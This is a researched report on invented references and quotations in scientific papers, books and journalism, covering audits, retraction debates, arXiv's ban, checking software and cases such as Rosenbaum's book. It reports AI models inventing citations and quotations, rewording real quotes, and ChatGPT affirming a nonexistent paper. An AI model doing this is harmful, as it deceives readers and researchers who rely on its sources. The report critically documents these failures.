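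Most of the gap probably comes from what the *Lancet* audit left out. It covered only references whose identifiers led to a record, so it skipped any fake for which a model had omitted the DOI or made up one that led nowhere. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect a fake only if the reference carried the identifier of a real work. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers' software had attached many of these identifiers by matching a fake to the most similar real paper. The same reader listed nine apparent fakes in a 2025 materials science article, all with DOIs that did not work. The audit would have missed all nine, even if the journal had been in PubMed Central.

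By a rough calculation, both audits could be right. The excluded references made up 23% of the total. If about 1.1% of those were invented, the overall rate would be 0.27%, the figure Zhao and colleagues give. Nobody has checked the excluded references by hand, so their true rate is unknown, but 1.1% is not implausible because most invented references should fall in this group.

The *Lancet* audit identifies specific references that somebody can check, but it misses most of the places where fakes are likely. The other method covers nearly all references, but it infers its total from a gap between two rates, and things other than fakes can contribute to that gap. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum and as good evidence of a trend.

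### Smaller samples, checked by hand

Several smaller studies had people verify each suspicious reference, which makes them a useful test of the large audits.

In the broadest analysis, described by Naddaf and Quill, *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers from five large publishers. Software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had sound references, and 13 were unclear. If the same rate, 65 in about 4,000, held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The rate is a minimum for the sample, because the journalists checked only 100 publications, but the five publishers may not be typical of others.

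In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences and found that 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 cited works that do not exist. Xu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also examined 56,381 published papers from AI and computer security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking, and 739 were confirmed as invalid. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) found 30 false references in 14 computing education papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest symposium, the number of false references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

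| Study | Papers covered | Earlier share affected | Latest share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | – | 1.6% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.6% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 0.76–0.98% (2020–24) | 1.6% (2025) |
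| Denny and colleagues | One computing education symposium | – | 2.3% (2026) |

Apart from the *Lancet* audit, the latest figures are all between 1.6% and 2.6%. They are fairly consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

These studies use different definitions, though. Xu and colleagues included real works cited under a badly garbled title. Of the 30 false references in computing education, 13 described works that do not exist. The other 17 gave a real title with at least some false authors, so a search by title alone would not catch them. One credited a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

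A small study, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The corrected version of November 2026 puts the share of invented references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words that followed, and it had mistaken pieces of tables for untraceable works. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, including three of the four that contained invented references.

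Zhao and colleagues' results are less prone to this kind of error because they took most of their arXiv references from the authors' source files, and subtracting the earlier rate removes the effect of any misreading that stays constant. İlter's corrected rate is about a third of their arXiv estimate, but 11 of the 13 fake references came from two papers, so a different set of 50 papers could easily give a rate several times higher or lower.

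### How much of the rise is due to AI?

False references are older than language models. The publisher Elsevier once made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) describes how the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed it, and Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that it had almost 400 citations in the Web of Science database. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 computer security paper that cited a conference paper missing from that conference's proceedings. They also found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for one real work, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

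On average, 0.89% of the conference papers that Xu and colleagues examined from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. These older kinds of error might therefore account for more than half of the affected papers from 2025. Almost none of the earlier errors count under stricter definitions. Denny and colleagues counted a reference only if it had clearly false details, and they found no such references in papers from 2021 to 2024.

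The timing fits AI use, but not neatly. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese newspaper, Topaz told 林 (2026) that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so AI-assisted papers began to appear in large numbers in mid-2024. But a paper submitted in spring 2023 would have come out by the end of that year, when the rate was still flat even though the available models invented references far more often than today's. Slow adoption probably explains part of the delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason: authors at first used chatbots mostly to polish text and only later had tools that search for sources and compile reference lists.

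Comparing papers gives better evidence. In the arXiv data, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held between individual papers. This does not prove that AI caused the invented references, because inexperienced authors might both use AI more and check references less. Still, it is hard to think of another change since 2023 that would produce invented references in the same subfields and papers that show signs of AI writing.

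A few authors have also confirmed that language models produced their false references. Topaz began the *Lancet* project after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary it was polishing. Topaz checked the citations but missed the error, which a journal editor caught. Brett Duane, who co-wrote the dental paper that miscited Cabanac, told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language model.

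Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers, are the other main suspected cause. The *Lancet* audit found two author names on 11 papers in a single surgical journal. The papers contained 15 invented references and covered topics as far apart as gut bacteria and gene-editing diagnostics. But paper mills can use language models too, so the two explanations overlap. Mills seem unlikely to account for most of the cases with only one or two fake references, and Topaz considers many of those cases honest mistakes.

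None of this shows where a particular reference came from. Sakai and colleagues warn against treating a fake reference as proof that AI wrote the paper, because authors also copy faulty entries from Google Scholar and reference managers. 41.5% of researchers surveyed by Xu and colleagues admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them. *Nature*'s sample doesn't show the origin of the fake references either, because Grounded AI ranked papers partly by how closely their errors resembled those in 20,000 papers it had generated with AI. The 65 confirmed cases were therefore bound to look like AI's work.

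The auditors used AI themselves, which drew criticism. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter gave too little detail about how its AI system worked. The team had validated the system on 500 records, and Topaz puts its accuracy at 91%. If that means 91% of the flagged references were invented, the real count is about 3,700 instead of 4,046. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure how many fakes the system missed. Neither problem is likely to explain the trend, because a system with a steady error rate would not raise twelve times as many false alarms in 2026 as in 2023.

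The error rates of reference-checking programs matter much more when nobody reviews the output. Badalova and Mayr ran five such programs on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. Each program wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. In a literature where only a few references in a thousand are invented, an unreviewed count from such software would consist almost entirely of false alarms.

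### Why the counts rose while the models improved

Although the best models now rarely invent a reference, published fakes were still increasing in early 2026. Both can be true, because the share of invented references in print depends on how many references authors take from a model without checking as well as on how often the model invents one:

share of references invented = share taken from a model unchecked × share of those that are invented.

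Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in 2023 authors took 0.2% of their references from a model without checking them, and 40% of those were fake. Fake references would then make up 0.08% of all references. If by 2025 authors took 5% that way and only 6% of those were fake, the share would be 0.3%. It would have almost quadrupled even though the model had become far more reliable. AI use did grow over this period. By the word counts described earlier, the share of biomedical papers with traces of AI roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

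Publication delays also hide recent improvements. A paper that appeared in February 2026 was probably submitted in the second half of 2025, and its author may have compiled the references months before that, possibly with a free or outdated model.

A model can also pass on a fake reference that it did not invent. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry for the work, marked "[CITATION]", which can then collect citations like a real paper. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find one such work, which had 43 citations. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited the same fake. A paid version sometimes recognised the fake. Zhao and colleagues found that works known only from other papers' reference lists have become much more common in Google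 Scholar since 2024. Better models will not remove these entries, and web search may help to spread them.

The latest counts in these studies come from the first half of 2026. The *Lancet* audit stopped in February, and Denny and colleagues took their data on April 1. Badalova and Mayr also mention a final check for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Sakai and colleagues had found 32 such papers in the main programme and companion volume the year before, but the checks may not be comparable.

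All these papers predate the models released in autumn 2026. If unreliable models are the main cause, the rate of fake citations should start to fall in papers published in 2027. If it keeps rising, the more likely causes are old models still in use and fake citations that authors and search tools copy from earlier papers.

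## What should happen to a paper with invented references?

Few people dispute that a journal should retract a paper whose references are mostly fake. The disagreement is about papers with one or two fake references, which made up 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit.

A journal can retract the paper, which warns readers not to rely on any of it, or correct one part and leave the rest in place. It can also publish an expression of concern to alert readers while it investigates. A finding of research misconduct is a separate decision, because it concerns the researcher and usually comes from the researcher's employer. Some of the disagreement comes from treating these decisions as one.

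### Retract every time, or ask what the reference was for?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued for retraction in a commentary published with the audit. *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026) quotes them as writing that a fabricated reference "is consistent with research misconduct and should be treated as such". In their view, anyone who agrees to be an author takes responsibility for the whole paper, including the references. They hope retractions will make other authors check more carefully.

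Authors are responsible for their references, but that doesn't settle what the penalty for invented ones should be. They are also responsible for mislabelled graphs, which journals normally correct.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the citation supports the study's results. Topaz, who led the audit, agrees. He would retract a paper if the invented references are central to its conclusions, but thinks "correction and transparency may be more proportionate" for one or two incidental ones.

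*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) gives the fullest argument about misconduct. US federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication as making up data or results. Most references are not data, since they give credit or background and the findings would stand without them. In a systematic review, however, the cited papers are the data. If a review of a drug's side effects reports that five of 100 articles mention a certain reaction, and those five articles do not exist, the finding is made up even though the other 95 articles are real. The same applies to bibliometric studies, which measure patterns in publications.

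To prove misconduct, an institution must also show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A 2024 federal rule describes recklessness as indifference to a known risk. Resnik and Hosseini argue that because language models are well known to invent references, an author who uses a model without checking its output is reckless.

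Critics could say this stretches a definition written in 2000. Resnik and Hosseini reply that they are applying its existing logic to a new situation. Their argument works well for the US definition of data, which covers material needed to validate findings, but less well for the EU definition they also quote, which excludes scientific publications.

Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically treat fake references as misconduct, because the definition includes "an element of intent", which institutions have to judge. Under the US rules, recklessness is enough, even without intent to deceive. But Hoch is right that no one can tell from a fake reference alone what the author knew or did. An author who checked 40 references and missed one was careless, while one who checked none was arguably reckless, and their papers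 may look identical. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone.

A journal can retract without waiting for such a finding. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends retraction when there are serious concerns about accountability for the research. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE also recommends it for misrepresentation, including "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence". A workflow in Science Editor, based on COPE's guidance, reserves corrections for small errors that do not affect the conclusions and are not associated with misconduct. An incidental fake reference could therefore lead to a correction or a retraction, depending on whether the editor thinks the authors hid their use of AI.

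### The two views applied to two papers

In the audit's urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. Each fake fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Bauchner and Rivara's rule requires retraction, and Topaz cited this paper as one that deserves it. Resnik and Hosseini would call it misconduct only if the references served as data and the authors were reckless. PLOS would leave the question of misconduct to the authors' institution, but in 2024 *PLOS ONE* retracted a paper with a smaller share of fakes, 18 out of 76 references. These views lead to the same outcome for the paper and differ only on what to call the authors' behaviour.

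They differ on the dental paper that miscited Guillaume Cabanac. Cabanac reported the false reference in January 2026, and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint he had written. The co-author Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the error did not affect the conclusions. If that is true, Topaz and Resnik would also correct the paper, while Bauchner and Rivara would retract it. Judging by the reference's role gives the more sensible result here, because retraction would have withdrawn the whole study over an error that the journal could fix by changing one entry. Cabanac is generally stricter than Topaz and compares a paper with invented citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts", but he would have the publisher issue an expression of concern before deciding between correction and retraction.

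Automatic retraction would also make false alarms more harmful. If 9% of the audit's flags were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, up to about 230 of the 2,564 papers with one or two flagged references would contain no invented reference. Somebody would have to check each paper before retracting it.

The weakness of judging a fake reference by its role in the paper is that someone has to decide what that role was, and the authors will usually say it was incidental. Counting the fakes is no substitute, as the review with five missing articles shows. Mohammad Hosseini called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate critical references from minor ones, so it cannot show how many papers would deserve retraction if fakes were judged by role.

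Discretion can also lead to no action at all. Vainker (2026), in *The Committee on Publication Ethics*, describes reporting three fake references in a 2024 meta-analysis of games in education and five in another education paper. The titles of the three in the meta-analysis suggest that two were earlier meta-analyses and one was about search tools, so they were probably not among the studies whose results the paper combined. A correction would therefore seem appropriate. Wiley, the publisher, took no action on either paper, and COPE replied that this choice "falls within the scope of editorial decision making". Vainker made the complaint, so this is only one side of the story, but it is hard to see why a known fake should remain in a reference list.

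### Does one fake show that the authors did not read their sources?

Some readers of Retraction Watch's report on the audit rejected any distinction between central and incidental fake citations. One called a fabricated citation "black and white evidence" that the authors had neither read the works they cited nor written the paper. The authors certainly can't have read the fabricated work, since it doesn't exist.

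The other references are harder to draw conclusions about, because a model can corrupt a reference to a real work that the author has read. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have documented how a translation tool, for example, caused the error and have shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. In those cases the publisher corrects the paper. But he said such references more often reflect broader problems with the content, which supports the readers' suspicion.

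An AI tool added a false reference while polishing a commentary for Topaz, but that only partly excuses authors whose papers contain invented references. Topaz told CBS News that such errors arise when an author states a fact and then asks AI for a citation. An author who works that way has not read the source, even if the stated fact is true.

Authors cited works carelessly long before language models existed. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis that found almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. Roughly half of those errors were major, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all. At that rate, a paper with 40 sources would seriously misrepresent about three of them. If one unread source justified retraction, journals would have to retract a large part of the medical literature. One commenter accepted that conclusion, but no journal could act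 on it.

A single invented reference is good evidence of poor checking but weak evidence that the findings are wrong. It is enough reason for an editor to check every other reference and ask the authors for an explanation. What the editor learns should help decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv has chosen a penalty that falls on the authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the terms on X in 2026, and 404 Media reproduced them. The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" in a paper that its authors left a language model's output unchecked. Dietterich's examples were:

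- hallucinated references;
- comments left by the model, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary;
- placeholder text, such as a note that a table's data are illustrative and need replacing with real numbers.

The penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's work before it can go on arXiv. The terms as announced set no minimum number of fake references, and they do not forbid authors from using language models.

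arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026). After the year is up, an author can ask for reinstatement. In a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will then require peer-reviewed work, but typically for only three submissions. According to daily.dev, a moderator must flag the violation, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

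arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they consented to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations of thousands of people, where it expects the group to identify and sanction whoever posted the paper. In a team of five, however, a co-author who never saw the reference list could lose access for a year, which is a serious penalty in fields where researchers depend on preprints.

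Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared the offence to one that merits a speeding ticket, not the death penalty, and received abuse on X for it, according to Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* arXiv's ban is much milder than a death penalty because it is temporary and authors can still publish elsewhere. A bigger doubt is whether arXiv can enforce it consistently. Zhao and colleagues estimate that nearly four in five invented references got past its moderators in 2025. arXiv now uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson says that screening tools go out of date quickly as AI changes and users adapt.

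### What journals do before and after publication

Several publishers described their policies on fake references in submissions to Naddaf and Quill, and Taylor & Francis gave Retraction Watch more detail.

| Publisher or venue | Response to invented references in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author; usually rejects it if problem references are more than a small proportion or seriously affect the manuscript's integrity |
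| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting the work |
| ICLR 2026, an AI conference | Rejected every paper with a confirmed fake |

The *Review of International Political Economy* is a Taylor & Francis journal, so an author can face a stricter rule at one journal than its publisher applies in general.

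Journals do much less after publication. When the *Lancet* audit ended in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland. Only about 45 papers had received a correction, retraction or other notice. In most of the other cases the publisher probably didn't know about the fake references, so the figure reflects poor detection more than leniency.

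But a fake reference can stay in a published paper even after it is publicly known. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature pharmacy journal cited a non-existent *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not updated the paper a year later.

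In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in the journal about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Taylor & Francis was already investigating when Retraction Watch published *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) in September.

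The publisher retracted the editorial on November 12 because the authors' replies had not resolved its concerns about the references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). Resnik and Hosseini's test would probably not classify this as misconduct, because an opinion piece has no data. The publisher's reason was closer to Bauchner and Rivara's principle that authors must be able to answer for what they publish.

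The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* also contacted the scholars named in the fake references. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, received an email on March 31 explaining that a paper had falsely cited six scholars, including her. The editor apologised and told them the paper had been retracted. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Richardson praises the editor's care and suspects that most such citations are never discovered. Notifying six people takes little work, and it lets them disown claims they never made.

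A journal should make any change to the paper public. Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that a public correction is necessary even when the invented reference does not affect the findings and the authors disclosed their AI use. Some journals have altered published articles without a notice, a practice known as stealth correction, which leaves earlier readers unaware of the error.

### How software checks a reference

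Reference-checking programs follow much the same steps, and one of the fake references that Naddaf and Quill reproduce shows how these programs work. It cites a 2022 review of single-session treatments for mental health, supposedly from the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The three named authors are real and have published together, and the volume and page numbers are plausible.

The program first splits the reference into authors, title, journal, year and DOI. It then looks up the DOI and searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Here the DOI begins like the journal's real ones but doesn't resolve, and a title search would return only similar papers. The program compares the closest record with the reference field by field, allowing for small differences in spelling or abbreviation. If too much differs, it passes the reference to a person,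 who can search the web and the journal's archive. Databases cover this journal well, so an article's absence from them is a strong sign that the reference is fake.

A reference can be invented even if its DOI works. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that in the 2025 experiment on mental health references, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented works, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A program that only followed the links would have passed all 21, but comparing the cited titles with the titles of the linked articles would have caught them.

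Checking flagged citations by hand is a lot of work. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, though the organisers would not say how many they rejected.

Many flags are false alarms, including 22 of the 100 publications that *Nature*'s journalists checked. Tay ran a checker on 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. It matched 93 and marked seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, some had an author's name in an unusual format, and others had a title that differed between versions of the same work. At that rate, a list of 40 real references would produce about three false alarms. Tay's sample contained no fakes, so the test did not measure how many the checker would miss.

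These programs are least reliable where databases are incomplete. The 13 publications that *Nature*'s journalists could not resolve included some that cited regional journals in languages other than English. If editors treat "not found" as "fake", they will wrongly accuse more authors who rely on such sources. A fake reference can also pass as real if a database contains a fake record of it.

Some academic search tools do part of the checking while they write. As Tay explains, the software labels each paper it retrieves, the model cites those labels, and ordinary code checks that every label belongs to a retrieved paper. If one does not, the model has to try again. This stops the model from adding a reference from memory, but the model can still misreport what a retrieved paper says.

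### Real works cited for claims they do not make

A checker that only confirms that a cited work exists will miss citations that don't support the claims attached to them. Resnik and Hosseini give two examples of faulty citations to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. One describes Kuhn's argument correctly but misspells his first name and gives the year as 1963 instead of 1962. The other gets every detail right but cites the book for a claim about ethical standards that Kuhn never made. Such a checker may flag the first citation, which would mislead nobody about Kuhn's ideas, and will pass the second.

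Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem" and that researchers are far from being able to detect them. A few newer programs attempt part of this task. SemanticCite, which Tay describes, compares a claim with the full text of the cited work and labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. It needs the full text, which is often behind a paywall, and it can also misinterpret a paper.

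## How do AI errors get past book and magazine publishers?

Journals can run a reference list through software and ask the authors about any references it can't find. This works less well for trade books because much of their evidence is quotation, and confirming a quotation means finding the interview, book or broadcast it came from. Most publishers leave that job to the author.

### Who checks a book

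Several people read a nonfiction book closely before it goes on sale, but few of them compare it with its sources.

| Reader | Main concern | Looks up quotations? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Structure, argument, what readers will want | Only if one sounds wrong |
| Copy-editor | Grammar, consistency, incomplete notes | Queries oddities, such as a name with two spellings |
| Proofreader | Mistakes in the typeset pages | No |
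| Lawyer (some books) | Libel, privacy, copyright | Only if one might lead to a lawsuit |
| Peer reviewer (academic books) | Whether the argument is sound and new | Rarely, but may spot a false reference in their own specialty |
| Fact-checker | Every checkable statement | Yes, but the author usually has to hire one |

Some magazines, most famously *The New Yorker*, employ fact-checkers who phone the people quoted and read the documents cited, but few book publishers do. A book can be ten or twenty times as long as a magazine feature, so a full check can cost thousands of dollars, and many books earn little.

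Contracts reflect this division of labour. An author typically warrants that the book is original and does not libel anyone or infringe copyright. In many nonfiction contracts, the author also warrants that statements of fact are true or based on careful research, and that following any instructions in the book will not injure the reader. The author usually agrees to cover the publisher's losses if any of these promises is false.

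A warranty determines who pays for an error but doesn't help anyone find it, and it matters mainly when somebody sues. An invented quotation that makes an expert sound wise is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so a publisher that checks mainly for legal risk has little reason to verify it.

### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum, who runs the nonprofit Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* on May 12, 2026. Kirkus Reviews lists the publisher as Matt Holt, an imprint of BenBella Books. Simon & Schuster distributed the book, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa wrote the foreword, and *Wired* ran an excerpt.

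Five days later Benjamin Mullin, a *New York Times* reporter, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mullin's report appeared on May 19 and also ran in the *Miami Herald* as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. It described more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book the *Times* reviewed.

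The technology journalist Kara Swisher told the *Times* she had never said the words attributed to her in Rosenbaum's book, which compared a language model to a mirror. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it and were also wrong. One described emotions as more than "reactions to truth", but she does not consider them reactions at all. A quotation from Meredith Broussard of New York University was real, but it came from a 2023 radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. The first half of a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre was accurate, but the second half was a paraphrase, which McIntyre considered fair.

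The Barrett quotations did the most damage because they misinform readers about both the science and who said what. The Broussard error is less serious, comparable to a wrong page number.

Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and took full responsibility. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and had said so in the acknowledgments. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, gives the final count as 26 faulty quotations. Harbinger (2026), in the podcast interview notes *Steven Rosenbaum*, says AI fabricated about 20. Both may be right if the larger number includes real quotations attributed to the wrong source.

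About 30 people had worked on the book, which went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says that editors and proofreaders challenged citations. According to him, the early hallucinations were easy to catch because a web address led nowhere or a quotation had no source, but false quotations that read smoothly went unnoticed. He adds that AI "fixed" some genuine quotations during editing.

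The first part of this is convincing. People who read for sense can miss errors in sentences that make sense, and language models are good at writing such sentences. The number of tracked changes is also less reassuring than it sounds, because tracked changes show how a draft differs from the previous draft, not from the source. If a model reworded a quotation before the editor received it, the editor sees nothing unusual.

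The second part explains only some of the errors. A model that polished McIntyre's words could have produced the half-true quotation, but the Barrett quotations have no original in her book. *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, an article about Rosenbaum's book, suggests how such quotations could arise. In it, Rosenbaum describes asking ChatGPT for five good quotes from a transcript and getting some that were not in it. He therefore knew that models invent quotations, and to be safe he would have had to check every one against its source.

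BenBella did not respond to the *Times*, and Simon & Schuster declined to comment. Rosenbaum said at the time that he was working with the editors to correct the text. He later paid for a page-by-page fact-check, as he would probably have had to do before publication too. He then published a revised edition with a new quotation that he had confirmed with Swisher.

New York University Press reacted far more severely to a smaller error. It withdrew C.W. Howell's *Designer Science*, a 2025 history of intelligent design, and said it was destroying its stock. According to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent*, Howell had mistaken a passage in a court ruling for a direct quotation from the biochemist Michael Behe. Howell called the misquotation a mistake. Authors can make this kind of mistake without AI, and the university press's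 checks missed it too.

Checking every quotation in a book is expensive, but checking a sample would probably have exposed the problem in Rosenbaum's. The book has more than 400 citations. Suppose it also had 400 quotations, 26 of them bad. A checker who picked 20 at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one bad quotation. At ten minutes each, that would have taken less than half a day. If only one of the 400 were bad, the same sample would have just a 5% chance of catching it, so the method is useful mainly for books with many bad quotations. A publisher could reasonably require such a check whenever an author says that AI helped with the research.

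### Magazines and a newspaper supplement

Articles can fail in the same way, and often fewer people read them before publication. In 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article that quoted sentences from software developer Scott Shambaugh's blog that were not in the blog. 404 Media reported that Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility for the AI-generated quotations. Searching the blog for the quoted words would have revealed the error in a minute.

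In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people misquoted describes a European journalist who apologised for using AI to fabricate quotations. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, had noticed suspicious statements in an article about a journalism project and contacted the people behind it.

Outsiders caught the errors in all these cases. A living person who is misquoted has a reason to complain, and a reporter can ask them about it. A false statement about a medieval harvest or a dead politician's motives has no such person to dispute it, so it could stay in print much longer.

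In the best-known newspaper case, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer supplement in May 2025 called "Heat Index", with a reading list of 15 books, only five of which existed. The fake titles included *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel the list credited to Isabel Allende. In a statement quoted by PEN America, a writers' organisation, the *Sun-Times* confirmed that the list "was created through the use of an AI tool".

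The newspapers had bought the supplement from the syndicator King Features. Bauder (2025), writing for the Associated Press, quotes the *Inquirer*'s publisher as saying its newsroom had no part in producing the supplement. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, said he was "completely at fault", but it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing his work.

The errors got through because the papers printed bought-in material under their own names without checking it. The *Sun-Times* promised new rules for such material. PEN America notes that the paper had lost a fifth of its staff to buyouts two months before the supplement ran, but the cuts probably explain little, since newsroom editors would not have read the supplement anyway.

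Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the press, from the *Mississippi Free Press* to *The New York Times*. The list shows that well-staffed papers make them too, but it includes only known failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many articles contain errors.

### Two academic books where AI use is unproven

Rosenbaum, Edwards and the *Sun-Times* all acknowledged that AI had produced the errors. Neither of the following academic books comes with such an admission.

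Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, faced allegations that her book *The AI Paradox* (Princeton University Press) contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. She denied that any reference was fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case (Retraction Watch, *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use*, 2026).

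The dismissal clears Dignum of the misconduct charge, but it does not mean the book's references are correct. Swedish law limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a researcher commits intentionally or through gross negligence, so wrong references are not necessarily misconduct. AI's involvement in the errors remains an allegation.

The second book is a 2024 Wiley collection about restoring biodiversity on former industrial land. An ecologist reading one chapter looked for a 2020 rewilding study by "Knijn et al." in *Ambio*, the journal named in the reference, but could not find it. She then checked the chapter's other references and told Retraction Watch that at least eight did not exist. She wrote to Wiley on September 7, 2026 and received only an automated reply. A spokesperson later told Retraction Watch that Wiley investigates all such concerns and would act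 once its investigation was finished, according to *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026).

If the ecologist is right, eight missing works are hard to explain as careless citation mistakes. A language model is a plausible source, but people can invent references too, and nobody has shown how the eight references got into the chapter. They had been in print for about two years before a reader reported them.

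That delay may be common for academic chapters. Michał Wójcik, a former neuroscientist, collects examples of large publishers releasing chapters with invented references or nonsensical images. In For Better Science's *A Book That Will Never Be Read* (2026), he describes books that publishers sell to libraries in subscription packages and almost nobody opens. He suspects that publishers and paper mills profit from the same system. Because he picked the chapters for their flaws, they cannot show how common the problem is or that publishers knowingly tolerate it.

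### Publishers' own AI tools

Both authors and publishers use language models. IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026) reports that staff at three major US publishers told *Wired* their employers use AI in marketing and communications. The staff worried about copyright, surveillance at work and losing their jobs.

In a second *Wired* article, from October 2026, which The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises, bestselling authors complained anonymously about publishers' use of AI. One said that marketing copy for a novel contained invented quotations from the book, and that the publisher "gaslit" the author when confronted. Others suspected that publishers were using AI to write promotional text or to suggest revisions, some of which did not make sense.

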